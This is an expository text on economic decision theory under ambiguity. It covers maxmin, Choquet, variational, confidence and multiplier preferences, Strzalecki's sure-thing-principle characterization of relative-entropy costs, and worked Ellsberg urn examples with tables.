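Gilboa and Schmeidler proved the theorem without cost functions, by finding one distribution for each profile. They scale a profile b so that I(b) = 1. Translation invariance extends the argument to profiles whose value is zero or negative. One set contains all profiles worth more than 1. A second set contains every profile that is nowhere better than some mixture of b and the constant profile 1. By certainty independence, each of these mixtures is worth 1, so by monotonicity no profile in the second set is worth more than 1, and the two sets do not overlap. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. Its weights, suitably scaled, form a distribution p with E_p(a) ≥ I(a) for every profile a and equality at b. C is the smallest closed convex set containing all these distributions.

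Her choices determine C uniquely, even if utility is bounded. If two closed convex sets differ, some utility profile has a different minimum expected value over each. We can shrink that profile to fit within the range of utility. Her choice between the resulting act and a constant act whose utility lies between the two minimums then reveals which set she uses.

If C contains only one distribution, she maximizes expected utility. Full independence has this effect, but so does the weaker axiom of indifference to mixing equally good acts, provided she also satisfies weak certainty independence. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* points out that anyone who satisfies weak certainty independence, uncertainty aversion and uncertainty seeking must maximize expected utility. Her I is both concave and convex, so it is a weighted average. The person described earlier, whose probability of red depended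 on how well off she was, was indifferent to mixing but did not maximize expected utility, because she violated weak certainty independence.

### Acts that rise and fall together

Two acts f and g are comonotonic if there are no states s and t with f(s) ≻ f(t) and g(t) ≻ g(s). In other words, they never disagree about which of two states is better. Comonotonic independence requires that, for any pairwise comonotonic acts f, g and h and every weight α strictly between 0 and 1,

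f ∼ g implies αf + (1−α)h ∼ αg + (1−α)h.

Comonotonic independence is based on the idea that acts which do well in the same states cannot hedge each other. A constant act is comonotonic with every act, so under this axiom any act and its certainty equivalent remain equally good when both are mixed with the same constant act. This amounts to certainty independence.

The resulting criterion is Choquet expected utility, in which a capacity v replaces the probability distribution. Number the states so that a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ. The value of the profile is then

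aₙ + (aₙ₋₁ − aₙ) v({1, …, n−1}) + … + (a₁ − a₂) v({1}).

She is sure of at least aₙ. Each further step up in utility is weighted by the capacity of the event in which she receives it. The steps are comonotonic bets, so the axiom lets us add their values.

Chateauneuf and Faro recall Schmeidler's result that when v is convex, as uncertainty aversion requires, the Choquet value equals the lowest expected utility over the core of v. The core contains every distribution p with p(E) ≥ v(E) for all events E. Choquet expected utility with a convex capacity is therefore a special case of maxmin expected utility.

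For example, suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and someone thinks any number of the 60 could be blue. Her capacity is ⅓ for red, "red or blue" and "red or green", ⅔ for "blue or green", and 0 for blue and for green. The core contains all distributions that give red a chance of ⅓. Suppose an act yields utility 2 for red, 5 for blue and 1 for green. Its Choquet value is 1 + 1 × ⅓ + 3 × 0 = 4/3. The lowest expected utility over the core is also 4/3, the expected utility if there are no blue balls.

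With two states, every maxmin preference has this form, but with three, comonotonic independence rules some of them out. Suppose another urn contains exactly twice as many blue balls as green ones, and nobody knows how many are red. If g is the chance of green, then blue has the chance 2g and red has the chance 1 − 3g, with g between 0 and ⅓. Someone who uses maxmin expected utility with all these distributions values a bet on green at 0 and a bet on "red or green" at ⅓, since the second bet's chance of winning is 1 − 2g. The two bets are comonotonic, so comonotonic independence would make their even mixture worth ⅙. But the mixture has expected utility ½ − g/2, whose minimum is ⅓. A larger g raises the chance of winning one bet and lowers the chance of winning the other, so the bets hedge each other even though they never rank two states in opposite orders.

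### A quadratic cost and mean–variance preferences

Certainty independence leaves room only for costs of zero and infinity. The variational axioms also permit everything in between, and they do not favor any particular shape. One popular choice, which Laeven and Stadje list next to relative entropy, is θ times the relative Gini index:

c(p) = θ Σ q(s) (p(s)/q(s) − 1)²

Here q is a reference distribution. Let m be the mean of the profile a under q. Minimizing E_p(a) + c(p) over weights that sum to 1 gives

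p(s) = q(s) [1 − (a(s) − m)/(2θ)],

and substituting these weights gives the value m − variance/(4θ), the mean–variance criterion. With two equally likely states and θ = ½, this is the quadratic cost 2(p−½)² from before.

The solution is a probability distribution only if no utility exceeds the mean by more than 2θ. Otherwise some p(s) is negative and the mean–variance criterion is no longer monotone, as we saw with the profile (10, 0). Utilities far below the mean don't cause this problem. The table illustrates this for θ = ½ when q gives the first state a 90% chance.

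| Profile | Mean | Half the variance | Mean–variance value | Variational value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| (0, 2) | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.056 |

The profiles (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same variance, but only (0, 2) has a utility more than 1 above its mean. The mean–variance criterion ranks (0, 2) below (0, 1), even though (0, 1) is worse in one state and the same in the other. The variational formula ranks (0, 2) slightly above (0, 1).

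### Confidence in place of cost

Now keep uncertainty aversion and risk independence, but replace weak certainty independence with worst independence. There is a worst consequence, with utility 0, and I is positively homogeneous. In the general representation, G(t, p) is the highest value she can reach with expected utility t under p. By homogeneity, doubling t doubles this value, so G(t, p) is t times a number that depends only on p. Calling that number 1/κ(p), we get

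V(f) = min over p of { expected utility of f under p, divided by κ(p) }.

The confidence function κ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by a small κ makes the result large, so distributions the decision maker has little confidence in rarely attain the minimum.

Chateauneuf and Faro add an axiom called bounded attraction for certainty. As we saw, adding k ≥ 0 to utility in every state raises an act's value by at least k. Their axiom limits the increase to δk, for some fixed δ ≥ 1. The decision maker can then disregard every distribution p with κ(p) below 1/δ and take the minimum over the rest.

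In one of their examples, r is the unknown chance of red and the decision maker's confidence in r is κ(r) = 4r(1−r), which reaches 1 only at even odds. Suppose she considers only chances with confidence of at least 0.75, which are those between 0.25 and 0.75. A bet on red that gives utility 1 if red and 0 if black is worth the minimum of r/κ(r), which is 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. A bet on black is worth the same, and a bet at known even odds is worth ½. If we add 1 to utility in both states, the bet on red gives 2 if red and 1 if black and is worth about 1.46, while the bet at even odds is worth 1.5. Her discount for the unknown odds falls from about 0.17 to 0.04, whereas variational preferences would leave it unchanged.

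In the earlier smooth model with a logarithmic φ, adding k to utility raises the value by at most 1.25k, so the threshold is 0.8.

A preference that has both a variational and a confidence representation must be maxmin expected utility. Its functional I is translation invariant and homogeneous, which together are equivalent to certainty independence, and certainty independence with uncertainty aversion gives the maxmin form. Conversely, if there is a worst consequence, every maxmin preference has both representations, and its confidence function can be 1 on the set of priors C and 0 elsewhere. In Chateauneuf and Faro's theorem this is the case δ = 1, where adding a constant k to utility in every state raises the value by exactly k.

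Confidence levels should be interpreted carefully, because different functions κ can produce the same choices. Suppose someone uses maxmin expected utility with a chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6. We could say that she has no confidence in a 30% chance, but Chateauneuf and Faro calculate that a confidence of 0.75 fits her choices equally well. At that confidence, the 30% chance gives the bet on red a value of 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, which equals her existing minimum for the bet, and it gives no act with nonnegative utilities a value below that act's existing minimum.

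### Certainty independence without uncertainty aversion

*Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) keeps certainty independence and drops uncertainty aversion, so the decision maker may like some hedges and dislike others. She unambiguously prefers f to g if mixing both with a third act never reverses the preference, that is, if αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h for every act h and every weight α. This ranking is usually incomplete, but it satisfies full independence. There is then a unique closed convex set C of distributions such that she unambiguously prefers f to g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in C.

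The value of an act always lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over C. Hence

V(f) = a(f) × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − a(f)) × (highest expected utility over C),

where a(f) is between 0 and 1. If a(f) could be any number for any act, this would say little more than that the value lies between the two extremes. But the theorem also requires a to be the same for two acts whose expected utilities rank the distributions in C in the same order. Maxmin expected utility is the case in which a is always 1. If two people have the same u and C, the one with the higher a for every act is more averse to ambiguity.

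C comes from her choices, so it may differ from the set of probabilities she has in mind, and a may not measure how pessimistic she is. Suppose she thinks the chance of red is between 0.2 and 0.8, and gives weight 0.7 to the lowest expected utility and 0.3 to the highest. She values a bet on either color at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. She values every act exactly as someone who uses maxmin expected utility with chances of red between 0.38 and 0.62, so in the theorem's formula C is this smaller interval and a = 1. With two states, a is always 0 or 1, unless C has only one element.

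Ghirardato and colleagues show that, with finitely many states, C is the smallest closed convex set containing the weights with which small changes in utility affect I, wherever I is smooth. For Ann, who made Ellsberg's typical choices but violated uncertainty aversion, the weight on red is 8/24 when red is the best or worst of the three colors, and 5/24 when it is in the middle. So C includes chances of red from 5/24 to 8/24, even though the experimenter has told her that the chance is ⅓. She values a bet on red at 8/24, the top of its range, so a = 0. She values a bet on "blue or green" at 16/24, the bottom of its range, so a = 1. She looks extremely optimistic about one bet and extremely pessimistic about the other, although she values both at their known odds. As in Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition of aversion, every violation of independence counts as a response to ambiguity.

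Jianming Xia, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, represents the same preferences as a game between two selves. An optimistic self chooses a set P from a family of sets, and a pessimistic self then chooses a distribution from P:

V(f) = max over P of min over p in P of { expected utility of f under p }

For the person with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the optimistic self could choose the interval from 0.38 to 0.80 when she bets on red and from 0.20 to 0.62 when she bets on black. The pessimistic self then chooses from that interval, which makes either bet worth 0.38. Under weak certainty independence, the optimistic self chooses a cost function instead of a set. Fabbri and colleagues, who credit Chandrasekher and coauthors (2022) with similar dual-self theorems, also prove that with risk independence alone, the optimistic self chooses a function G, which replaces the cost function as it does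 in the uncertainty averse case.

### Means, dispersion and mirror images

The dual-self formula is not the only way to write preferences that satisfy weak certainty independence but not uncertainty aversion. Grant and Polak, in *Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion*, use

V(f) = μ − ρ(d),

where μ is the mean utility of f under a given distribution, d lists the deviations from μ in each state, and ρ measures how much she dislikes them. Translation invariance does the work. The profile is μ + d, so its value is I(μ + d) = μ + I(d), and we can set ρ(d) = −I(d).

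This calculation works for any distribution, so we cannot use it to find the one that represents her beliefs. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes Toward Variation*, identifies that distribution by comparing complementary acts. Two acts f and f′ are complementary if their even mixture is equally good in every state, which means that their utilities add up to a constant. For example, a bet on red and a bet against red are complementary. Complementary independence requires that, for any two complementary pairs (f, f′) and (g, g′), if f ≽ f′ and g ≽ g′, then αf + (1−α)g ≽ αf′ + (1−α)g′.

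The idea is that mirror images vary equally around their means, so she should apply the same adjustment to both. Their ranking then depends only on the means and reveals a unique baseline distribution p. In the mean-dispersion formula, this makes ρ(d) equal to ρ(−d). (If utility is bounded both above and below, a further axiom is necessary to ensure equal adjustments.) Siniscalchi writes the value as

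V(f) = E_p(a) + A(E_p(ζ₁a), …, E_p(ζₙa)),

where a is the profile of f. Each ζ is a list of numbers, one for each state, with mean zero under p, so that E_p(ζa) is the covariance of ζ with the act's utility. It represents one source of ambiguity. The function A, which is zero at zero and unchanged when all its arguments change sign, converts exposure to these sources into an adjustment.

In Siniscalchi's example, Ellsberg's three colors are equally likely under p. There is one source, with ζ equal to 0 for red, 1 for blue and −1 for green, and A(x) = −|x|. Writing the utilities for the three colors as a_R, a_B and a_G, we get

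(a_R + a_B + a_G)/3 − |a_B − a_G|/3 = a_R/3 + (2/3) min{a_B, a_G}.

The person who thinks there could be any number of blue balls from 0 to 60 has these preferences. The same choices can therefore be described by a maxmin, a Choquet or a vector formula. In the vector formula, a bet on "blue or green" needs no adjustment because the ambiguity about blue cancels the ambiguity about green.

Siniscalchi also shows that the definitions of aversion differ within this family. Uncertainty aversion holds exactly when A is concave and never positive, and the preferences are then variational. If A is never positive but not concave, the decision maker is still averse in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense, relative to some benchmark.

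Some variational preferences lack the symmetry that the vector formula requires. With the Gini cost above, (2, 0) is worth 0.18 less than its mean, while its mirror image (0, 2) is worth about 0.14 less than its mean. For small profiles the criterion is the mean minus half the variance, so the baseline must be q, and no other baseline can be used to equalize the adjustments.

### Distorting known odds

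All the criteria so far satisfy risk independence, so they reduce to expected utility when the odds are known. This excludes the Allais paradox, in which people violate independence in choices among ordinary lotteries, for example by giving extra weight to certainty. Laeven and Stadje replace the expected utility of each lottery with its rank-dependent utility U. For a lottery that gives a prize x with chance t and a worse prize y otherwise,

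U = ψ(t)u(x) + (1 − ψ(t))u(y),

where ψ is a weighting function that distorts known chances. The value of an act is then

V(f) = min over p of { Σ p(s)U(f(s)) + c(p) }.

This formula reduces to the variational formula if ψ(t) = t, and to John Quiggin's 1982 rank-dependent theory if there is no ambiguity.

Because of the distortion ψ, a decision maker can take the worst case over unknown odds and still violate Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion. Suppose the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, winning has utility 1, and ψ(½) = 0.35. With maxmin expected utility over the unknown chance, a bet on either color is worth 0.4. Mixing the two bets evenly with a roulette wheel gives a known 50% chance of winning, which is worth only 0.35, so she prefers either bet to the mixture. Laeven and Stadje therefore define hedging by averaging utilities instead of chances. Averaging the utilities of the two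 bets gives a sure prize with utility ½ whichever color comes up. This is worth 0.5, so she prefers it to both bets.

In their version of weak certainty independence, the third prospect must be comonotonic with the two she compares and must also have known odds. The following example shows why the odds must be known. Urns A and B each hold 25 balls and together contain 25 red and 25 black ones. Urn C also holds 25 balls, drawn from a separate stock of 30 red and 20 black. Each urn has a bet that pays $100 if a random number from 1 to 25 is no higher than the number of red balls in that urn. All three bets use the same random number, so their payoffs rise and fall together once the contents of the urns are fixed. She may prefer C's bet to A's because C's stock has 30 red balls and the stock for A and B has only 25, but prefer A's once she also holds B's. Every red ball missing from A is in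 B, so B's bet hedges A's but not C's.

Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, accommodate both paradoxes with a single hedging axiom that covers lotteries as well as acts. Their decision maker has a set of distributions over states and a set of weighting functions, and applies the worst of each. Laeven and Stadje note that those weighting functions are all convex, whereas their own ψ can be S-shaped, as experiments often find.

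### Axioms and formulas

Each row of the table assumes weak order, monotonicity, continuity and nondegeneracy, and omits some technical conditions. E_p is the expected utility of f under p, and R(p, q) is the relative entropy of p from q. Strzalecki obtains the entropy term in the multiplier row by adding Savage's sure-thing principle to the variational axioms.

| Axioms | Preferences | Value of f |
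|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Expected utility | E_p for a single p |
| Comonotonic independence | Choquet expected utility | Choquet value under v |
| Comonotonic independence, uncertainty aversion | Choquet expected utility with convex v | min of E_p over the core of v |
| Certainty independence, uncertainty aversion | Maxmin expected utility | min of E_p over C |
| Weak certainty independence, uncertainty aversion | Variational | min over p of { E_p + c(p) } |
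| Weak certainty independence, uncertainty aversion, sure-thing principle | Multiplier | min over p of { E_p + θR(p, q) } |
| Worst independence, risk independence, uncertainty aversion, bounded attraction for certainty | Confidence | min of E_p/κ(p) over p with κ(p) ≥ 1/δ |
| Risk independence, uncertainty aversion | Uncertainty averse | min over p of G(E_p, p) |
| Certainty independence | Dual-self maxmin | max over P of min over p in P of E_p |
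| Weak certainty independence | Mean-dispersion, or dual-self variational | μ − ρ(d), or max over c of min over p of { E_p + c(p) } |
| Weak certainty independence, complementary independence | Vector expected utility | E_p + A(covariances with each ζ) |
| Risk independence | General dual-self | max over G of min over p of G(E_p, p) |
| Laeven and Stadje's versions of weak certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, without risk independence | Rank-dependent variational | min over p of { Σ p(s)U(f(s)) + c(p) } |

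## Multiplier preferences and the sure-thing principle

The variational axioms permit many cost functions, so anyone who wants to calculate with the formula has to choose one. Economists usually choose relative entropy. Strzalecki lists models of monetary policy, taxation and asset prices that use it, and notes that it keeps the calculations tractable. Strzalecki's theorem shows how a person with this cost function behaves, because it derives relative entropy by adding one axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle, to the variational axioms.

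### Relative entropy as a cost

The relative entropy of a distribution p from a reference distribution q is

R(p, q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where states with p(s) = 0 contribute nothing. If p gives positive probability to a state that q rules out, R(p, q) is infinite. It is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, and it is convex in p, so θR(p, q) meets the conditions for a cost function whenever θ is positive.

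Relative entropy reflects how easily one could tell two distributions apart from data. Suppose q gives a bet an even chance of winning, but the true chance is 0.269. The relative entropy is then 0.111, so each draw adds 0.111, on average, to the log likelihood ratio in favor of the truth. After 20 draws the total is about 2.2, so the results are typically about nine times as likely under the true distribution as under q.

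Let a be the utility profile of f. Multiplier preferences value f at

V(f) = min over p of { E_p(a) + θR(p, q) }.

A higher θ makes it more costly to depart from q, so it represents more trust in q. The minimum has an explicit formula. Write Z for Σ q(s)e^(−a(s)/θ), and let p\*(s) = q(s)e^(−a(s)/θ)/Z. Substituting p\* into the definition of relative entropy shows that, for every p,

E_p(a) + θR(p, q) = −θ ln Z + θR(p, p\*).

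The last term is zero at p = p\* and positive everywhere else. So p\* attains the minimum, and

V(f) = −θ ln Σ q(s)e^(−a(s)/θ).

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive the same result with a Lagrange multiplier and call the change from q to p\* "exponential tilting." It shifts probability from high-utility states to low-utility states. Similarly, Ellsberg wrote that the people who violated Savage's axioms acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicated, though they did not actually expect the worst.

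Suppose someone's utility is linear in dollars, and she can win $100 by betting on the color of a ball from an urn with unknown contents. Her q gives her an even chance of winning, and θ = 100. The tilted chance of winning is 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269. With that chance, the expected payoff is $26.89 and the entropy penalty is $11.10, so the bet is worth $37.99 to her, compared with $50 for a bet at known even odds.

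### A fixed penalty or a fixed set of models

Hansen and Sargent (2015), in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, a translation of their 2001 paper, compare this criterion with another one. Under constraint preferences, the decision maker takes the lowest expected utility over all distributions whose relative entropy from q is at most η:

min { E_p(a) : R(p, q) ≤ η }.

This is maxmin expected utility with a particular set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does not specify that set, and Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, recommend using relative entropy to build it from a single model.

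The next table compares the two criteria for a bet on the unknown urn. With θ = 100 in the multiplier criterion and η = 0.111 in the constraint criterion, the two minimizing distributions agree when the prize is $100.

| Prize | Multiplier value | Its minimizing chance of winning | Its relative entropy | Constraint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.88 | 0.475 | 0.001 | $2.69 |
| $100 | $37.99 | 0.269 | 0.111 | $26.89 |
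| $1,000 | $69.31 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | $268.94 |

Under the constraint criterion, the lowest chance of winning is always 0.269, so the bet's value is proportional to the prize. Under the multiplier criterion, the chance of winning used to value the bet falls as the prize grows, and the value never exceeds θ ln 2. With linear utility and θ = 100, this limit is about $69.31, so a person would prefer a sure $70 to a million-dollar bet on the unknown urn.

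The two criteria therefore rank acts differently, and Hansen and Sargent point out that, for a given η, no θ makes the rankings agree. They can still lead to the same decision. Suppose a person with constraint preferences chooses an act f\*. Let θ be the Lagrange multiplier on her entropy constraint at f\*, and write K for constraint values and V for multiplier values. Every distribution she considers has an entropy of at most η, so K(f) ≥ V(f) − θη for every act f, with equality at f\*. If she finds f\* at least as good as f, then

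V(f) − θη ≤ K(f) ≤ K(f\*) = V(f\*) − θη.

Someone with multiplier preferences and this θ therefore also finds f\* at least as good as f. In the table, a person with η = 0.111 and a person with θ = 100 both take the $100 bet over a sure $20, but only the first would take a sure $30 over the bet. *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) explains that the θ that matches a given η depends on the plan under consideration.

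Researchers disagree somewhat about which parameter to hold fixed. According to Strzalecki, applied work uses multiplier preferences because they are easier to handle. In *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), Hansen and Sargent say the constraint problem is the one they are really interested in. The bound η has a statistical meaning that does not depend on the stakes, whereas a given θ can correspond to very different amounts of entropy. The last row of the table illustrates their concern. A 1-in-20,000 chance of winning is easy to distinguish from even odds, because a single win would be strong evidence against it. At high stakes, then, the minimizing distribution is difficult to interpret as one that the decision maker seriously suspects.

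### The sure-thing principle

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote Savage's example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property. He would buy it if he knew the Democratic candidate would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy it, even though he does not know who will win.

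To turn this idea into an axiom about choices, write f_E h for the act that agrees with f on the event E and with h elsewhere. The sure-thing principle requires that, for every event E and all acts f, g, h and h′,

f_E h ≽ g_E h implies f_E h′ ≽ g_E h′.

The two acts on the left differ only on E, and so do the two on the right. Replacing their common part therefore must not change their ranking. (Savage used the name more loosely, for an informal idea that also motivated another of his axioms. He called this one P2.)

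Baccelli and Hartmann show that, for a complete and transitive ranking, the axiom is equivalent to a form of the businessman's reasoning. Divide the states into finitely many events, and suppose that f_E h ≽ g_E h for each event E. Start with g and replace it with f on one event at a time. By the sure-thing principle, no replacement makes the act worse, whatever the act yields on the other events. The last replacement produces f, so f ≽ g.

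In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, the events in the axiom are sets of states, such as the victory of a particular horse, and do not include results of the roulette wheel. If they did, a mixture αf + (1−α)h would agree with f when the wheel stops in one region and with h otherwise. The axiom would then let us replace h, at a fixed weight, with any other act in both of the mixtures being compared without changing their ranking, which, as we saw, implies full independence. Strzalecki's theorem allows ambiguity aversion because it applies the sure-thing principle only to the horse race.

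### Strzalecki's theorem

An event is nonnull if changing an act on that event alone sometimes makes the decision maker strictly better off. Strzalecki assumes that there are at least three disjoint nonnull events. Under this assumption, the decision maker's preferences satisfy the six variational axioms, weak monotone continuity and the sure-thing principle if and only if the multiplier formula ranks all acts as she does for some nonconstant affine utility function u, some countably additive distribution q and some θ that is positive or infinite. Her choices determine q uniquely and u up to its zero and unit. If θ is finite, they also determine θ once we fix the unit of u. Doubling all utilities requires doubling θ.

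Tan Wang's earlier characterization took q as given and compared choices made with different reference distributions. In Strzalecki's theorem, q comes from a person's ranking of acts, so an observer does not have to know beforehand which model the person trusts most.

The theorem needs three events because the sure-thing principle is too weak with only two. Suppose two acts agree in one of two states. If more utility in a state is always strictly better, the act that does better in the other state is preferred, whatever the acts' common outcome, so the axiom holds automatically. For example, with the earlier quadratic cost 2(p−½)² and utilities between 0 and 1, the value of a profile strictly increases in both utilities. The sure-thing principle therefore holds, but no value of θ gives a multiplier preference with the same ranking.

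For the proof, start with a finite number of states. The variational axioms provide u and a concave, translation-invariant functional I, so we can work with utility profiles. By the sure-thing principle, the way the decision maker trades off utility among any group of states does not depend on her utility in the remaining ones. Gerard Debreu showed that, if at least three states matter, a continuous ranking with this property has an additive form:

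v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + vₙ(aₙ).

Each state could still have a function of its own. Strzalecki rules this out with a result he proved together with Grant and Polak, which uses the fact that variational preferences have a benchmark distribution q in Ghirardato and Marinacci's sense. If the functions are smooth, there is a short argument. The benchmark never assigns a profile less than I does, and the two agree on constant profiles. Near a constant profile, the decision maker must therefore trade off small changes in utility at rates given by q. This is true at every utility level k, so the slopes v₁′(k), …, vₙ′(k) are always in the proportions q(1), …, q(n). Hence each v_s is q(s) times a common function φ, apart from an additive constant, and

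W(f) = Σ q(s)φ(u(f(s)))

ranks all acts as she does. This is second-order expected utility. It is a special case of the smooth ambiguity model, with a list of distributions that each make one state certain. Uncertainty aversion makes φ concave.

Translation invariance determines the form of φ. Since adding k to utility in every state does not change any ranking, φ(x) and φ(x + k) are two utility functions for the same expected utility ranking of profiles. Such functions can differ only in their zero and unit. For every k there are therefore numbers α(k) > 0 and β(k) such that

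φ(x + k) = α(k)φ(x) + β(k) for all x.

Differentiating gives φ′(x + k) = α(k)φ′(x). Raising x by k multiplies the slope of φ by the same factor at every x, so the slope must be constant or exponential. Up to the choice of zero and unit, φ(x) must then be x, e^(x/θ) or −e^(−x/θ), and concavity excludes e^(x/θ). Strzalecki does not assume that φ is differentiable and instead relies on the known solutions of the original functional equation. Economists use the same argument, with x as money rather than utility, to show that constant absolute risk aversion requires linear or exponential utility.

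If φ is linear, the decision maker maximizes expected utility under q, which is the case θ = ∞. If φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), she ranks acts by −Σ q(s)e^(−a(s)/θ). Applying the inverse of φ preserves the ranking and gives −θ ln Σ q(s)e^(−a(s)/θ), which equals the minimum over p of E_p(a) + θR(p, q). With infinitely many states, Strzalecki applies the additive form to every finite partition of the states that contains at least three nonnull events and shows that the resulting φ's and probabilities are consistent across partitions. Weak monotone continuity makes q countably additive.

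The converse is easier. If two acts agree outside E, the second-order formula gives them the same terms for states outside E. These terms cancel when we compare the acts, so the sure-thing principle holds.

### Why no other cost function works

The proof used nothing about relative entropy until its last step. It shows that any variational preference with a second-order form must have a linear or negative exponential φ, and the entropy formula then gives the cost θR(p, q), or expected utility in the linear case. No other measure of the distance between distributions can take its place. (If utility is bounded, we can sometimes change the cost of distributions that never attain the minimum, but this does not alter any choices.)

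The relative Gini index illustrates the problem. Suppose there are three equally likely states and θ = ½. A profile is then worth its mean minus half its variance, as long as no utility exceeds the mean by more than 1, which is true of the four profiles below.

| Profile | Value |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.222 |
| (0.38, 0.38, 0) | 0.237 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.556 |
| (0.38, 0.38, 1) | 0.544 |

The first two profiles give the same utility in the third state, and the second profile is better. Raising utility in that state from 0 to 1 in both profiles reverses their ranking, which violates the sure-thing principle. Unlike the exponential, which can be evaluated one state at a time, variance depends on how utilities in different states compare, so the value of the first two utilities cannot be separated from the third.

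Conversely, no other second-order expected utility preference is variational. For example, as in the earlier smooth model, a logarithmic φ makes the discount for ambiguity shrink when utility rises equally in every state, which violates weak certainty independence.

### Expected utility twice over

People with multiplier preferences follow expected utility in two domains. They rank lotteries with known odds by expected utility with the function u. If an act gives a sure prize in each state, only the state is uncertain, and they rank the act by the expectation under q of −e^(−u/θ). This is also expected utility, but with a more concave function, so they are more averse to uncertainty about the state than to known risks. Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul named this property second-order risk aversion.

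The two-urn pattern appears when we compare bets on the unknown urn with lotteries. In the example with θ = 100, bets on red and black from the unknown urn are worth $37.99 each, and a bet on the known urn is worth $50. An observer who saw only bets on the unknown urn, or only lotteries, would find no departure from expected utility.

As a result, a single source of uncertainty is not enough to identify θ. Strzalecki compares someone who has utility z for a prize z and θ = 1 with someone who has utility −e^(−z) and trusts q completely. Both rank acts that give a sure prize in each state by the expectation of −e^(−z) under q, so they make the same choices among those acts. Bets on a roulette wheel easily tell them apart, because only the second is averse to known risks. More generally, any expected utility preference over acts that give a sure prize in each state has a multiplier form for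 every θ, as long as its utility function is bounded above.

This makes it hard to interpret data on saving or asset prices. An investor who holds few stocks may distrust her model of stock returns, or she may trust it and dislike risk. Hansen and colleagues use the equivalence to solve problems in whichever form is most convenient, including one in which the decision maker holds more pessimistic beliefs. To learn which description fits a person, we would need to observe choices that involve a second source of uncertainty.

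### Three colors in one urn

Ellsberg's three-color problem uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The typical subject prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefers a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green".

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or green | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Blue or green | $0 | $100 | $100 |

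Suppose the colors are the states, and let E be the event that the ball is red or blue. On E, the bet on "red or green" pays the same as the bet on red, and the bet on "blue or green" pays the same as the bet on blue. If the ball is green, both options lose in the first choice and both win in the second. The sure-thing principle therefore requires that a subject who prefers the bet on red to the bet on blue also prefer "red or green" to "blue or green".

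The second-order formula leads to the same conclusion. Preferring red to blue requires q(red) > q(blue), while preferring "blue or green" to "red or green" requires q(blue) > q(red). Changing φ does not alter these requirements, because every bet has the same two prizes. If each color is a state, multiplier preferences therefore exclude one of the best-known patterns of ambiguity aversion.

Other variational preferences permit the pattern. Let the cost be 100 times relative entropy when p gives red a chance of ⅓, and infinite otherwise. With linear utility and equal reference probabilities, the bet on red is worth $33.33 and the bet on blue only $25.33, while "blue or green" is worth $66.67 and "red or green" $58.66. This decision maker takes the chance of red as given, whereas ordinary relative entropy lets the minimizing distribution change it even though she knows the odds.

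Alternatively, we can keep multiplier preferences and treat red as a known risk. Imagine that the wheel first decides, with chances ⅓ and ⅔, whether the ball is red. The only states are then the colors a ball would have if it were not red. The bet on red is now a constant act that wins with a chance of ⅓. The bet on blue wins with a chance of ⅔ in one state and never wins in the other. With linear utility, θ = 100 and equal reference probabilities, the two descriptions give these values:

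| Bet | Each color is a state | Red is a known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $23.66 | $33.33 |
| Blue | $23.66 | $27.88 |
| Red or green | $54.72 | $61.21 |
| Blue or green | $54.72 | $66.67 |

The last column has the typical pattern. It does not violate the sure-thing principle, because the bets on red and blue no longer agree in any state. The description also seems reasonable, since the experimenter has announced the odds of red. In the middle column, the bet on red is worth $23.66, almost $10 less than a roulette bet with the same announced odds.

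But the change makes the theory harder to test, because the results now depend on how the modeler divides one draw into a known part and an unknown part. We could instead let the states be the 61 possible numbers of blue balls and treat the whole draw as a lottery whose odds depend on the state. If all 61 numbers are equally likely under q, the bet on blue is worth $31.43. This is still less than the bet on red is worth, but the difference shrinks from $5.45 to $1.90 with the same θ and urn.

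The two-urn problem requires a similar modeling decision. It is consistent with multiplier preferences because bets on the known urn are treated as lotteries. If the colors from both urns were treated as states, all four bets would be acts with sure prizes, and the decision maker would again rank them by expected utility.

### Measuring θ

The difference in value between a bet on the known urn and a bet on the unknown urn reveals θ. If utility is linear and the person considers the two colors interchangeable, a bet on the unknown urn with a prize of 100 has the value

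y = −θ ln(½ + ½e^(−100/θ)).

The value rises with θ, so each y between 0 and 50 corresponds to exactly one θ.

| Value of the bet on the unknown urn | θ |
|---|---|
| 48.8 | 1,000 |
| 43.8 | 200 |
| 38.0 | 100 |
| 28.3 | 50 |
| 13.7 | 20 |

Someone who values the bet at about 38 therefore has θ = 100. When θ is large, the discount is close to the variance of the payoff divided by 2θ, which is 1,250/θ here. For θ = 100, this approximation gives 12.5, while the exact discount is 12.0.

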